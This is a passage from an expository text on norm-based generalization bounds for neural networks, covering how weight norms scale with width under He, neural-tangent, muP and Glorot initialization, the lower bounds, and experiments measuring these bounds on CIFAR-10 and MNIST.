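In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived a variance for initial weights that has become a standard choice for ReLU networks. Before the ReLU, the output of a unit with k inputs is a sum of k products, with variance k × (variance of a weight) × (average squared input). The previous layer's ReLU removes the negative half of the signal, so the average squared input is half the variance of that layer's sums. The variance therefore stays the same from layer to layer if each weight has variance 2/k. With any other value, the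 signal shrinks or grows exponentially with depth.

In an h × h layer, each unit has h inputs and each weight has variance 2/h. Three of the measures follow by addition:

- A row has h squared entries that average 2/h. Their sum is about 2, so the row's length is about √2, or 1.41.
- The matrix has h such rows, so its Frobenius norm is about √(2h).
- The (2,1) norm adds the h row lengths and comes to about h√2.

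The spectral norm is harder to bound because the direction that the matrix stretches most depends on the matrix. If we fix a vector x of length 1 in advance, Wx has h entries of variance 2/h, so its length is about √2. The spectral norm is the largest value of y·(Wx) over all x and y of length 1. For one fixed pair, this value is random with standard deviation √(2/h). A grid fine enough to approximate all pairs needs exponentially many points in h, say e^{ah} for some constant a. The largest of e^{ah} such values is at most about √(2ah) standard deviations, which is √(2ah) × √(2/h) = 2√a and does not depend on h.

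Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, sketch this argument and give the exact constant. A p × q matrix of independent standard normal numbers has an average spectral norm of at most √p + √q, and large matrices come close to this bound. For the h × h layer, the bound is √(2/h) × 2√h = 2√2, or about 2.83, at any width. At h = 1,000, the chance of a spectral norm above 3.01 is less than one in a thousand. As h grows, the spectral norm approaches the same value for weights that are not normally distributed, provided they are independent and have mean zero, equal variance and a finite fourth moment.

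| h × h layer, entries of variance 2/h | h = 1,000 | h = 4,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row length | 1.41 | 1.41 | none |
| Spectral norm | 2.83 | 2.83 | none |
| Frobenius norm | 44.7 | 89.4 | 2× |
| (2,1) norm | 1,414 | 5,657 | 4× |
| Stable rank | 250 | 1,000 | 4× |
| PAC-Bayes factor, √(h × stable rank) | 500 | 2,000 | 4× |
| Covering factor, (2,1) norm / spectral norm | 500 | 2,000 | 4× |

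The last two rows give the factors that a single layer contributes to the PAC-Bayes and covering bounds. Both equal h/2, so they grow at the same rate as the VC bound. For four layers and B Π‖W_i‖ = γ, these two spectral bounds equal the VC bound, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The product of the spectral norms does not depend on the width in this example. For four layers it is 2.83⁴, or 64. The product of the Frobenius norms is (2h)^{L/2}, or 4h² for four layers. Widening the layers from 1,000 to 4,000 units raises it from 4 million to 64 million.

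### One hidden layer on image data

In a real network, the input dimension and the number of classes stay fixed while the hidden layer gets wider. Take one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and c = 10. The first matrix U has h rows and d columns, and the second matrix V has c rows and h columns. Give each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, so 2/d in U and 2/h in V. (He and colleagues point out that the first layer does not need the 2, because no ReLU acts on the input. Leaving it out would divide the norms of U by √2 at every width.)

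Each row of U still has length √2, so ‖U‖_F = √(2h). V has c = 10 rows of length √2 at every width, so ‖V‖_F = √(2c). The product of the Frobenius norms is therefore 2√(hc).

The random-matrix formula gives the spectral norms:

- ‖U‖ ≈ √(2/d) × (√h + √d) = 1.41 × (1 + √(h/d))
- ‖V‖ ≈ √(2/h) × (√h + √c) = 1.41 × (1 + √(c/h))

As the layer widens, the spectral norm ‖V‖ falls slowly toward 1.41. The spectral norm ‖U‖ is close to 1.41 for a narrow layer, reaches 2.83 at h = d, and then grows roughly like √h. Spectral norms are thus independent of width only when both dimensions of the matrix grow together.

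| h | ‖U‖ | ‖U‖_F | ‖U‖_F × ‖V‖_F | ‖U‖₂,₁ × ‖V‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.70 | 16 | 72 | 328 |
| 2,048 | 2.57 | 64 | 286 | 4,380 |
| 32,768 | 6.03 | 256 | 1,145 | 66,700 |

The last column is the first layer's share of the covering bound, before dividing by the margin. The corresponding term of the PAC-Bayes bound, √h × ‖U‖_F × ‖V‖, has the same value because all rows of U have about the same length.

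Over this range the width rises 256-fold, the Frobenius product 16-fold and the last column about 200-fold. The number of weights, h(d + c), is proportional to h, so the VC bound also rises only 16-fold. For a single hidden layer at its initial weights, the two spectral bounds grow faster with width than the VC bound they were meant to replace.

### The growth depends on a convention

So far the variance has followed one rule. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) describes a family of rules, defined by how three things scale with h: a fixed multiplier in front of each weight matrix, the initial size of the trainable numbers, and the learning rate (the size of the training steps). Three of these rules matter here.

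**Standard scaling** has no multipliers, so the trainable matrix is the weight matrix. Its entries have a variance proportional to one over the number of inputs, as above.

**Neural-tangent scaling** comes from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). The trainable parameters start with variance 1 at every width, and the network multiplies each matrix by one over the square root of its number of inputs. This scaling doesn't change which functions the network can represent, but it makes the gradients smaller, so training moves the weights less.

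Yang and Hu proposed **maximal update parametrization**, or muP, which keeps the standard variance in the first and hidden layers but gives the output layer a variance proportional to 1/h² instead of 1/h. It also sets a separate learning rate for each kind of layer.

The theorems apply to networks without multipliers, so a bound must use the matrix that multiplies the layer's input, including any fixed factor in front of it. In neural-tangent scaling with h = 1,000, the trainable h × h matrix has a spectral norm of about 63, but including the fixed factor reduces the norm to about 2. Using the trainable matrix alone multiplies the product of spectral norms by √h, or about 32, for every layer after the first. With the fixed factor included, neural-tangent scaling gives the same initial norms as standard scaling, up to a constant.

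muP needs the same care because it exists in two forms. Yang and Hu's original version has a multiplier of √h in the first layer and 1/√h in the last. The version in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) has no multipliers and puts all the scaling into the initial variances and learning rates. *Tensor Programs V* also explains how to choose the constants so that muP and standard scaling agree at one "base" width. For a fair comparison, the next table uses a base width of 128. The table also includes Glorot initialization, which sets the variance to 2/(inputs + outputs) and was the default in TensorFlow when Yang and Hu wrote.

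| Scaling of the one-hidden-layer network | Frobenius product, h = 128 | Frobenius product, h = 32,768 | ‖U‖₂,₁ × ‖V‖, h = 128 | ‖U‖₂,₁ × ‖V‖, h = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, neural-tangent | 72 | 1,145 | 328 | 66,700 |
| Glorot | 68 | 335 | 309 | 19,500 |
| muP | 72 | 72 | 328 | 4,170 |

Under muP, ‖U‖_F still grows like √h, but ‖V‖_F shrinks like 1/√h, so the Frobenius product does not change with width. The spectral bounds still grow, but only like √h. Under Glorot initialization, the rows of U get shorter once h exceeds d, and the Frobenius product levels off near 2√(dc), about 350.

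These are values before training, when a muP network's scores approach zero as h grows. A small norm product does not tighten the bound if the scores are equally small, because the bound divides by the margin. But the scores can become large during training while ‖V‖ stays of order 1/√h, because the hidden layer's output is a vector of length about √h and training turns the rows of V toward it.

muP does not solve the problem for deeper networks, because it leaves the hidden h × h matrices at the standard variance. With L layers and fixed d and c, the Frobenius product grows like h^{(L−1)/2} under standard scaling and like h^{(L−2)/2} under muP. That removes the growth for two layers, but for four layers the product still grows in proportion to h.

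A random h × h hidden matrix that preserves the length of its input on average must have entries of variance 1/h, which gives it a Frobenius norm of √h. A variance of 1/h² would keep the norm at 1, but it would also shrink a typical signal by a factor of √h in every hidden layer. Yang and Hu note that a network with this initialization gets stuck at its starting point. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this kind of scaling fails for networks with more than four layers, because in the infinite-width limit they start at a point where the gradient is zero.

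### Initial weights and updates grow differently

Training adds updates to the initial matrix, and an update can have a very different shape. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, asked how large both should be if a wide network is to learn features. By this they mean that the vector of hidden values changes substantially during training, relative to its own length, at every width. Their answer is that the spectral norm of each weight matrix, and of each update to it, should scale like

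√(number of outputs / number of inputs).

Under the spectral condition, the spectral norm of a hidden h × h matrix stays constant as h grows, while the first layer's scales as √(h/d) and the output layer's as √(c/h). Standard scaling breaks this condition at the output layer, where the spectral norm stays near 1.41 instead of shrinking. When training turns the output weights toward the hidden vector, whose length grows like √h, the scores can blow up. Yang and Hu found that standard scaling needs a learning rate proportional to 1/h to prevent this, and that very wide networks trained this way stop learning features. Yang and colleagues show that, among stable scalings of this family, only μP satisfies the spectral condition throughout training. *Extending μP* (2026) extends the condition to more optimizers.

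The spectral norm is usually only an upper limit on how much a matrix stretches its input, but in two cases the actual stretch has the same order of magnitude. A random matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs stretches a typical vector by at least about half its spectral norm. A gradient update from a single training example stretches the vector that entered the layer by exactly its spectral norm, because the update has rank 1 and that vector is its only input direction. Updates from many examples keep much of this low-rank structure. In a network with 300 units per hidden layer on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that the stable rank of an update stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, even for large batches.

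An initial matrix and an update with the same spectral norm therefore differ in every other measure. For an h × h matrix, without constants:

| | Initial weights | One update under muP |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 1 | 1 |
| Stable rank | h | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | √h | 1 |
| Typical entry | 1/√h | 1/h |

In these measures, the initial matrix behaves like the identity matrix, and the update behaves like a matrix whose entries are all 1/h. At h = 10,000, an update can match the initial weights in spectral norm and still have only a hundredth of their Frobenius norm. So the common remark that "the weights don't move" in very wide networks can be roughly true in Frobenius norm, relative to their initial size, but false in spectral norm.

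Yang and colleagues measured how much training changed the middle weight matrix of three-layer ReLU networks with 16 to 4,096 units per hidden layer, using 200 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. Under muP, the spectral norm of the change, divided by the matrix's initial spectral norm, was about the same at every width. The same ratio in Frobenius norm shrank as the width h grew. Under neural-tangent scaling, even the spectral-norm ratio fell like 1/√h.

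Training does not remove the growth that the hidden layers cause in the bounds. Yang and colleagues prove that at any fixed time in training, as h increases, a hidden matrix under muP has a spectral norm of constant order and a Frobenius norm of order √h. The updates are too small in Frobenius norm to cancel the random initial weights. The stable rank therefore stays proportional to h, and so do the factors that the layer contributes to the PAC-Bayes and covering bounds. The theorem assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with the width, but in the experiment the predicted pattern held over 10,000 steps, more than the width of any of the networks.

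### The assumption behind "wider means larger norm"

A wider layer need not have larger norms, since the extra units could have zero weights. The norms grow when the layer has many units of similar size whose weights do not shrink fast enough as the width increases.

If all h rows of a matrix have length ρ, its Frobenius norm is ρ√h and its (2,1) norm is ρh. To keep the Frobenius norm constant as h grows, ρ must fall as 1/√h. To keep the (2,1) norm constant, ρ must fall as 1/h. When a layer is widened from 128 to 32,768 units, its rows must therefore become 16 times shorter to hold the Frobenius norm constant and 256 times shorter to hold the (2,1) norm constant. Under standard scaling, the rows of the first layer do not get shorter, because each unit has the same d inputs at every width.

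This happens even if the rows are not independent. Suppose the h rows of a square layer are identical and have length √2. The spectral norm is then √(2h) and the stable rank is 1, compared with 2.83 and h/4 for independent rows. The PAC-Bayes bound multiplies the spectral norm by √(h × stable rank), and the product is √h × ‖W‖_F = h√2 in both cases. Similar units reduce the stable rank, but the larger spectral norm cancels the gain. A bound of this type improves only if the rows become shorter or the network can reach the same margin with smaller weights.

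In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) study networks with one hidden layer and attribute the growth of the first layer's Frobenius norm to random initialization. They add that hidden layers in practice are usually dense, with many units of comparable size.

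## Is the dependence on width a weakness of the proofs?

A bound can grow with width for two reasons. Wide networks may be able to fit more noise than narrow ones with the same norms, or the norms may themselves grow with width, so that a wide network never satisfies the norm limits that a narrow one does. The first possibility is a mathematical question, which has been almost completely answered for networks with one hidden layer, while the second depends on training.

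Lower bounds can settle whether the dependence on width is a weakness of the proofs, while an upper bound may contain the width h only because of how it was proved. A lower bound exhibits networks within the norm limits that match random signs well, which shows that the class has at least a certain Rademacher complexity. Uniform convergence requires low complexity, so no proof of uniform convergence that uses only the same norm limits can avoid the lower bound.

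The first lower bound for spectral norms does not depend on width. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the product of the spectral norms can be as large as r, the complexity of ReLU networks is at least of order Br/√n. Their proof uses only networks that compute linear functions, which two ReLU units can do because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same construction with networks of width 2 and extends it to other activations. The lower bound shows that the product of spectral norms is unavoidable, but it leaves open whether the extra factors in the covering and PAC-Bayes bounds are also unavoidable.

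### Norms between spectral and Frobenius

An h × h matrix stretches vectors by different factors along h perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values s_1, …, s_h. The Schatten p-norm combines them into one number:

(s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_h^p)^{1/p}.

The Schatten p-norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values (the trace norm) when p = 1 and the Frobenius norm when p = 2. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the largest singular value, which is the spectral norm. A given upper limit on the norm restricts the matrix less as p grows.

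Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound for the whole family. If the Schatten p-norm of layer i may be as large as M_i, there are inputs of length at most B and a loss function with slope 1/γ for which

R ≥ constant × (B M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L / γ) × h^{max(0, 1/2 − 1/p)} / √n.

| Limit on each layer | p | Width factor | At h = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 1 | 1 |
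| Schatten 4-norm | 4 | h^{1/4} | 10 |
| Spectral norm | ∞ | √h | 100 |

Any norm limit with p above 2 lets the complexity grow with width. At p = 2 this growth disappears, and the formula matches the Frobenius upper bound except for the depth-dependent factor.

The proof places n/h examples in each of h perpendicular directions, and the first layer is a diagonal matrix with a separate weight for each direction. If the examples have random signs, the signs in each direction add up to about ±√(n/h). The weight is positive where the sum is positive and zero elsewhere, so roughly h/2 directions each contribute about √(n/h) times their weight. The total is of order √(nh) times the weight per direction. Under a spectral limit M, every direction can have weight M. Under a Schatten-p limit M, h equal weights can be at most M × h^{−1/p} each. Multiplying by √(nh) and dividing by n gives h the exponent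 1/2 − 1/p.

This construction has a gap for networks with more than one layer, because it needs an activation that takes the maximum over all units, which ReLU does not do. With ReLU alone, the loss function has to take the maximum, and then the network needs h outputs. In their 2018 paper on overparametrization, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore interpret the factor as √c, where c is the number of classes. For ten classes, √c is about 3 at any width.

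### Why the Lipschitz constant understates capacity

Neyshabur and colleagues closed the gap with a network that has one hidden layer of ordinary ReLU units and a single output. The first weight matrix, U, and the second, V, both have spectral norm 1. The input dimension equals h, and the n examples again fall into h groups, each made up of copies of one coordinate vector.

1. Start from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1/√h or −1/√h and whose columns are perpendicular. It only rotates or reflects its input, so its spectral norm is 1.
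2. Add up the random signs in each group. Where the sum is negative, replace the group's column with zeros. This cannot raise the spectral norm. The result is U.
3. Set every output weight to 1/√h, so that V has length 1.

An input from group j gives the hidden units the entries of column j. If the column is zero, the output is 0. Otherwise, typically half of the units receive +1/√h and half receive −1/√h. ReLU removes the negative half, so the output is (h/2) × (1/√h) × (1/√h) = 1/2. If a column has more negative than positive entries, its signs can be flipped first, so the network outputs at least 1/2 on every group it is meant to pick out and 0 on the others. With inputs of length 1, the complexity is at least about 0.18 × √(h/n). For a linear function with the same norm product, it is at most 1/√n.

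Without ReLU the construction fails, because the positive and negative entries cancel. The network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input, is at most ‖U‖ × ‖V‖ = 1 with or without ReLU. But a linear function has the same slope everywhere, so to output 1/2 on 2,048 of 4,096 perpendicular inputs and 0 on the rest, it needs a weight vector of length about 23. The ReLU network's output can rise from the origin in 2,048 directions without ever being steep, because the inputs are 1.41 apart and a Lipschitz limit constrains only how quickly the output changes between them.

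The class of functions with a given Lipschitz constant is very large in high dimensions. Golowich and colleagues bounded the complexity of all such functions, whatever network computes them, and the bound shrinks like n^{−1/d}, where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. The bound doesn't depend on width or on any norm except the spectral norm. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, halving the bound would take 2^{3072} times as many examples.

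For one hidden layer and one output, the Frobenius upper bound has order √(h/n) when both spectral norms are 1, because the Frobenius norm of U is at most √h times its spectral norm. The lower bound has the same order, so the factor of √h is necessary and no further dependence on width is needed. The covering and PAC-Bayes bounds give h/√n for a matrix like the Hadamard matrix, so they contain a second factor of √h that comes only from the proofs.

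The question is less settled for deeper networks. Neyshabur and colleagues extend the construction by making the middle layers identity matrices, which still gives growth of √h. The covering bound allows growth up to h, and the product of Frobenius norms allows faster growth than that with four or more layers.

### Counting examples instead of complexity

One objection to all of these results is that Rademacher complexity grows with the size of a network's outputs, while a classification error is never more than 1, however large the score. A class could therefore have a high complexity merely because its scores are large. Linear functions, for example, can label at most about d points arbitrarily with margin γ, where d is the input dimension, even when the norm limit allows a much larger Rademacher complexity.

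Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, met the objection by bounding the number of points that networks can label arbitrarily, their fat-shattering dimension. It is a lower limit on how many examples any method needs if it has to work for every distribution. They showed that if only the spectral norms are limited, with ‖U‖ × ‖V‖ at most s, networks of width h can shatter of order

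h × (Bs/γ)²

points, provided the input dimension is large enough and the expression is large compared with h. Doubling the width doubles the number of examples needed.

An h × h matrix whose entries are +1/√h or −1/√h at random shows the source of the growth. Its spectral norm is about 2 at any width, because the signs mostly cancel. Taking the absolute value of every entry makes them all 1/√h and raises the spectral norm to √h. At h = 10,000 the norm rises from 2 to 100, even though no entry grows in magnitude. ReLU has half this effect, since it is the average of a number and its absolute value.

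Vardi and colleagues proved that, with a Frobenius limit, a number of examples of order (B‖V‖‖U‖_F/γ)², times logarithms of n, suffices at any width. Their proof covers any 1-Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0, whereas the earlier Frobenius proofs needed homogeneity, but it requires the activation to act on each unit separately. For activations that mix units, *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) describes a lower bound by Daniely and Granot, in which networks of width h with bounded Frobenius norm shatter h points of length √d.

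The same lower bound can also be used to study how smooth a function can be if it fits noise. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured in 2021 that a network with h hidden units can fit n generic points with noisy labels only if its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/h). For 50,000 points, that is about 10 with 500 units and about 1 with 50,000. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves this, up to a logarithmic factor, for activations with a kink and weights of any size. It also gives a ReLU network of width 2n that attains the bound. It is not known whether networks with far fewer units than examples can attain it, though the paper's experiments are consistent with this. Under a spectral limit, then, extra units allow a network to fit noise with a smaller Lipschitz constant.

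### Smooth activations

The lower bounds for spectral norms use the kink of ReLU at zero. In the construction, h/2 pairs of units receive +1/√h and −1/√h, and each output weight is 1/√h. ReLU keeps the positive input and sets the negative one to zero, so each pair adds 1/√h × 1/√h = 1/h to the output. The output is therefore 1/2 at any width.

If σ is smooth, its graph is almost a straight line near zero, and the two halves of a pair cancel except for a term from the curvature. This term is of order 1/h instead of 1/√h. With a curvature of 1, the output is 5,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.005, and it shrinks as the layer widens.

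Smoothness also yields an upper bound. Suppose σ(z) = z². Then (w·x)² is a sum over pairs of input coordinates, with the products x_a x_b as its variables and w_a w_b as its coefficients. The whole network is therefore a linear function of the d² products. An input of length B gives a vector of products of length B², and the coefficients of the network form a vector of length at most ‖V‖ × ‖U‖². The bound for linear functions then gives

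R ≤ ‖V‖ × ‖U‖² × B² / √n,

with neither the width nor the Frobenius norm of U. The same argument works for every power of z. Vardi and colleagues combine the powers for any activation that equals a power series, σ(z) = a_1 z + a_2 z² + …, and obtain

R ≤ ‖V‖ × ( |a_1| t + |a_2| t² + |a_3| t³ + … ) / √n, with t = ‖U‖B.

The bound doesn't depend on width, but it contains a series that can be very large. They apply the theorem to a smoothed ReLU that approaches ReLU as its parameter r increases. With t = 2, their formula for the series gives about 124 at r = 1 and about 40 million at r = 2. The bound becomes useless long before the activation looks like ReLU, and they leave open whether the dependence on the norm can be improved.

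For deeper networks, the proof covers only activations that are powers. With z² in two hidden layers, the bound contains the sixth power of the spectral norm and the fourth power of the input length, because the outputs can be that large. *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization* (2024) covers deep networks that parameterize the length and direction of each unit's weight vector separately. With smooth activations and output weights of bounded length, its bound is of order √(L/n) and does not depend explicitly on width.

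### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies one short list of weights, called a filter, to many patches of the input. Each row of the weight matrix contains the same filter in a different position, so the layer cannot give every unit its own weights, as the lower bounds require. The spectral norm of the matrix is at least the Euclidean norm of the filter, so a limit on the spectral norm already restricts all the weights that training can choose.

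For one convolutional layer followed by a linear output, Vardi and colleagues found that spectral control suffices. The number of examples needed is at most

2 × O × (B‖V‖‖U‖/γ)²,

where O is the largest number of patches that contain the same input coordinate. It is 1 if the patches do not overlap. For a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time it is 9, whether the image has a thousand patches or a million.

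If the layer ends by taking the maximum over all patches, dependence on width returns, but only as log h. Vardi and colleagues proved that this logarithm is unavoidable. In their example, the filter has a single nonzero weight whose position encodes the labelling. Since p examples have 2^p labellings, a filter with 2^p possible positions for that weight can produce them all, using 2^p patches.

Width in these theorems means the number of patches for a single filter. Engineers usually widen a convolutional network by adding filters, and the theorems do not cover that.

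### When the input dimension stays fixed

In all of the lower bounds with a √h factor, the input dimension is at least as large as the width. For image data, the input dimension is fixed however wide the network is, and for CIFAR-10 it is 3,072.

The Frobenius norm of an h × d matrix is at most √min(h, d) times its spectral norm. For one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, the width factor under spectral control is therefore at most √3072, about 55. Widening the layer beyond 3,072 units does not increase the largest possible Frobenius norm if the spectral norm stays the same, but with random initial weights the spectral norm keeps growing. In deeper networks, the matrices between hidden layers are square, so their width factor can reach √h, which grows without limit.

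The Frobenius bound may also be too pessimistic when the dimension is fixed. Write S for B‖V‖‖U‖_F/γ. Ignoring logarithms, Vardi and colleagues' upper bound allows about S² shattered points, while their lower bound for fixed d is the smaller of hd and S√d. If S is 1,000 and d is 3,072, the most points a wide network can shatter is between about 55,000 and about a million. They had no upper bound that used the small dimension, and listed finding one as an open problem.

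### What "size-independent" means

Bounds that limit Frobenius norms or the sum of absolute weights at each unit do not depend on width. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) accordingly describes norm-based bounds as independent of width for a fixed depth and norm budget. This is correct, but keeping the norm budget fixed while widening a layer is a severe restriction.

Limiting a layer's Frobenius norm makes width stop mattering because it prevents the layer from using the extra width. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so a layer with norm 2 can preserve or amplify at most four perpendicular directions, whether it has 10 units or 10,000. With 512 units, its rows have a typical length of 0.09, compared with 1.41 under standard random initialization.

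Even a Frobenius norm of 2 per layer makes the bound large in a deep network, because the product of the norms over L layers is then 2^L. For example, with ten layers and input norms equal to the margin, the Frobenius bound with its constants requires about 2,200 examples to bring the complexity down to 0.1 if every layer has norm 1, and about 2.3 billion if every layer has norm 2. The version without an explicit depth factor has a slower rate of n^{−1/4}, as *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also points out, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples instead of four.

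Some recent work looks for conditions between the spectral norm, which is too weak, and the Frobenius product, which is too strict. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) compares bounds under Frobenius, rank and purely spectral limits. In these comparisons its own measure depends less on depth, and in some of them also less on layer width. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) uses Schatten norms with small p, which favor matrices of nearly low rank. Other work measures the weights by their distance from initialization. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) proves lower bounds under Frobenius limits on this distance.

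There is an argument that the norms of a trained network should not grow with width. Vardi and colleagues cite proofs that gradient training of ReLU networks with the logistic loss is biased toward a small sum of squared weights, even without weight decay. Rescaling the two layers against each other does not change the function, and the scaling that minimises the sum of squares makes it equal to 2 × ‖V‖ × ‖U‖_F. So with one hidden layer and one output, the bias favours a small value of the product in the Frobenius bound. A wide network can also copy any narrower one by setting the extra units to zero, so the smallest Frobenius product that achieves a given margin cannot rise as the width increases. If training found that smallest product, the bound would never get worse for wider networks.

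Ordinary training ends far from that point. Neyshabur and colleagues stopped training when the training loss reached 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the Frobenius norm of the first layer fell and then rose as they added units, and they attribute the rise to the random initial weights.

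## What happens to test error, and to the bounds, as networks get wider?

The bounds for a real network depend on the weights that training finds, so learning how those weights change with width requires training networks of many widths and computing the bounds for each. In experiments of this kind, which researchers have run since 2017, norm-based bounds mostly perform poorly, although they perform well when all the networks compared have the same width.

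### At a fixed width, norms follow the difficulty of the task

The best evidence for norm-based bounds is Bartlett and colleagues' AlexNet experiment, in which margins normalized by the spectral complexity distinguished networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random labels. Larger normalized margins mean a smaller bound.

Normalized margins also ranked other tasks in a sensible order. They were far larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits on which many methods reach a test error of about 1%. When Bartlett and colleagues gave the digits random labels, the margins dropped below those for CIFAR-10 with true labels and slightly below those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay made no visible difference to the margins.

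In their 2017 paper, Neyshabur and colleagues mixed 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images with varying numbers of randomly labelled ones and trained a convolutional network on each mixture. Every network classified the 10,000 correctly labelled images without a mistake, but networks trained with more random labels had higher test error. The norms, taken relative to the margin, were a good indicator of which networks would do worse.

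In both experiments, however, the architecture never changed, so they leave open whether the norms can also compare networks of different widths.

### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in the same 2017 paper, with two-layer networks on MNIST. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and wider networks had lower test error. All the norm-based measures fell as the width rose to 128 units. Beyond that, the product of Frobenius norms rose again, as did the ℓ1 path norm (the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the absolute product of the weights along the path). The spectral norm began to rise after 512 units. A variant of the path norm that sums the squared products kept falling, but its bound also multiplies by the number of hidden units, which cancels the improvement. So the bounds are lowest a little above the width at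 which the network first fits the data, while test error is lowest for the widest networks.

In 2018, Neyshabur and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in their paper on overparametrization. They first trained eleven versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10. Each version had about √2 times as many channels as the one before, so the widest had about 32 times as many as the narrowest. They flipped and cropped the images at random but used no weight decay or dropout (switching off random units during training). Training ended when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.001 or after 1,000 passes through the training set. Test error kept falling as width increased, even beyond the width needed to fit the training set completely.

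Neyshabur and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with one hidden layer, for which they could compute all the bounds. They trained networks of 13 widths, doubling from 8 to 32,768 units, on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They again used no weight decay or dropout, and also no batch normalization (rescaling each unit's values within a batch). Training stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough to reach zero training error, but much wider networks had lower test error than the 128-unit ones. The widest CIFAR-10 network had about 101 million weights, or some 2,000 for each training image.

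Neyshabur and colleagues make the bounds comparable across widths in two ways. They stop training every network at the same loss, which largely removes the effect of training time on the norms. They also set the margin γ at the 5th percentile of each network's training margins. About 5% of the training examples then count as margin errors at every width, so differences between the bounds come from the complexity term.

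They computed every bound with its constants and logarithms and expressed it as an effective capacity C, such that the bound on the gap is roughly √(C/n). A bound is vacuous once C exceeds the number of examples, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. As the width increased:

- The VC bound rose steadily, because C is proportional to the number of weights.
- The bound from the product of Frobenius norms fell at first and then rose.
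- The covering and PAC-Bayes bounds also fell and then rose, even though Neyshabur and colleagues used the random initial weights as reference matrices, which makes these two bounds as small as possible for weights that stay near their starting point.

All of these values were larger than the number of examples, so none of the bounds guaranteed anything at any width. Only a new bound, built from each unit's distance from its starting weights, fell over the whole range of widths, and it was vacuous too.

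The experiment does not show why the older bounds fall before they rise. Narrower networks needed more epochs to reach the target loss, and a network with barely enough units probably has to make some of its weights large. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 whose third layer shrinks from 100 units to 10. Narrowing the layer lowered the intrinsic dimension of its representation but raised the network's Lipschitz constant, most of all at small widths. The generalization gap did not improve consistently. Narrowing a layer is therefore not a reliable way to get a network with small norms.

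The later rise has different causes in different bounds. It comes mostly from the initial weights in the Frobenius product and from the explicit √h in the PAC-Bayes bound. The covering bound, with the initial weights as reference, depends on how much the weights change during training. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the bound's growth mainly to the (2,1) norm of that change, which is large when many units move by similar amounts.

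### Repeating the measurement in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 experiment used networks with one hidden layer, which was a simplification even then. Newer studies have computed the same bounds for deeper and wider networks.

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* describes networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units. The other seven had the same width as each other, which varied between networks from 64 to 4,096. Training ran for 200 epochs with weight decay. All the networks reached a training error of 0.02% or less, so the generalization gap nearly equals the test error.

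| Width of the seven layers | Weights | Generalization gap | Covering bound | VC bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 million | 2.05% | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁸ |
| 128 | 6.2 million | 1.87% | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 9.6 × 10⁸ |
| 256 | 6.7 million | 1.91% | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 512 | 8.4 million | 1.86% | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| 1,024 | 14.2 million | 2.15% | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁹ |
| 2,048 | 35.2 million | 1.60% | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁹ |
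| 4,096 | 114.9 million | 2.10% | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |

The numbers in the last two columns are complexity values before division by n. The covering bound falls by a third up to a width of 256 and then rises sevenfold, much as in 2018, even though weight decay penalizes large weights. The gap varies between 1.6% and 2.2% with no trend, so extra width neither helped nor hurt here. The covering bound grows more slowly than the VC bound over the whole range, but it is between about 700,000 and 3 million times as large. Much of that difference must come from the depth. A network with nine hidden layers has ten weight matrices, and if each had a spectral norm of 5, the product of the norms would be almost 10 million.

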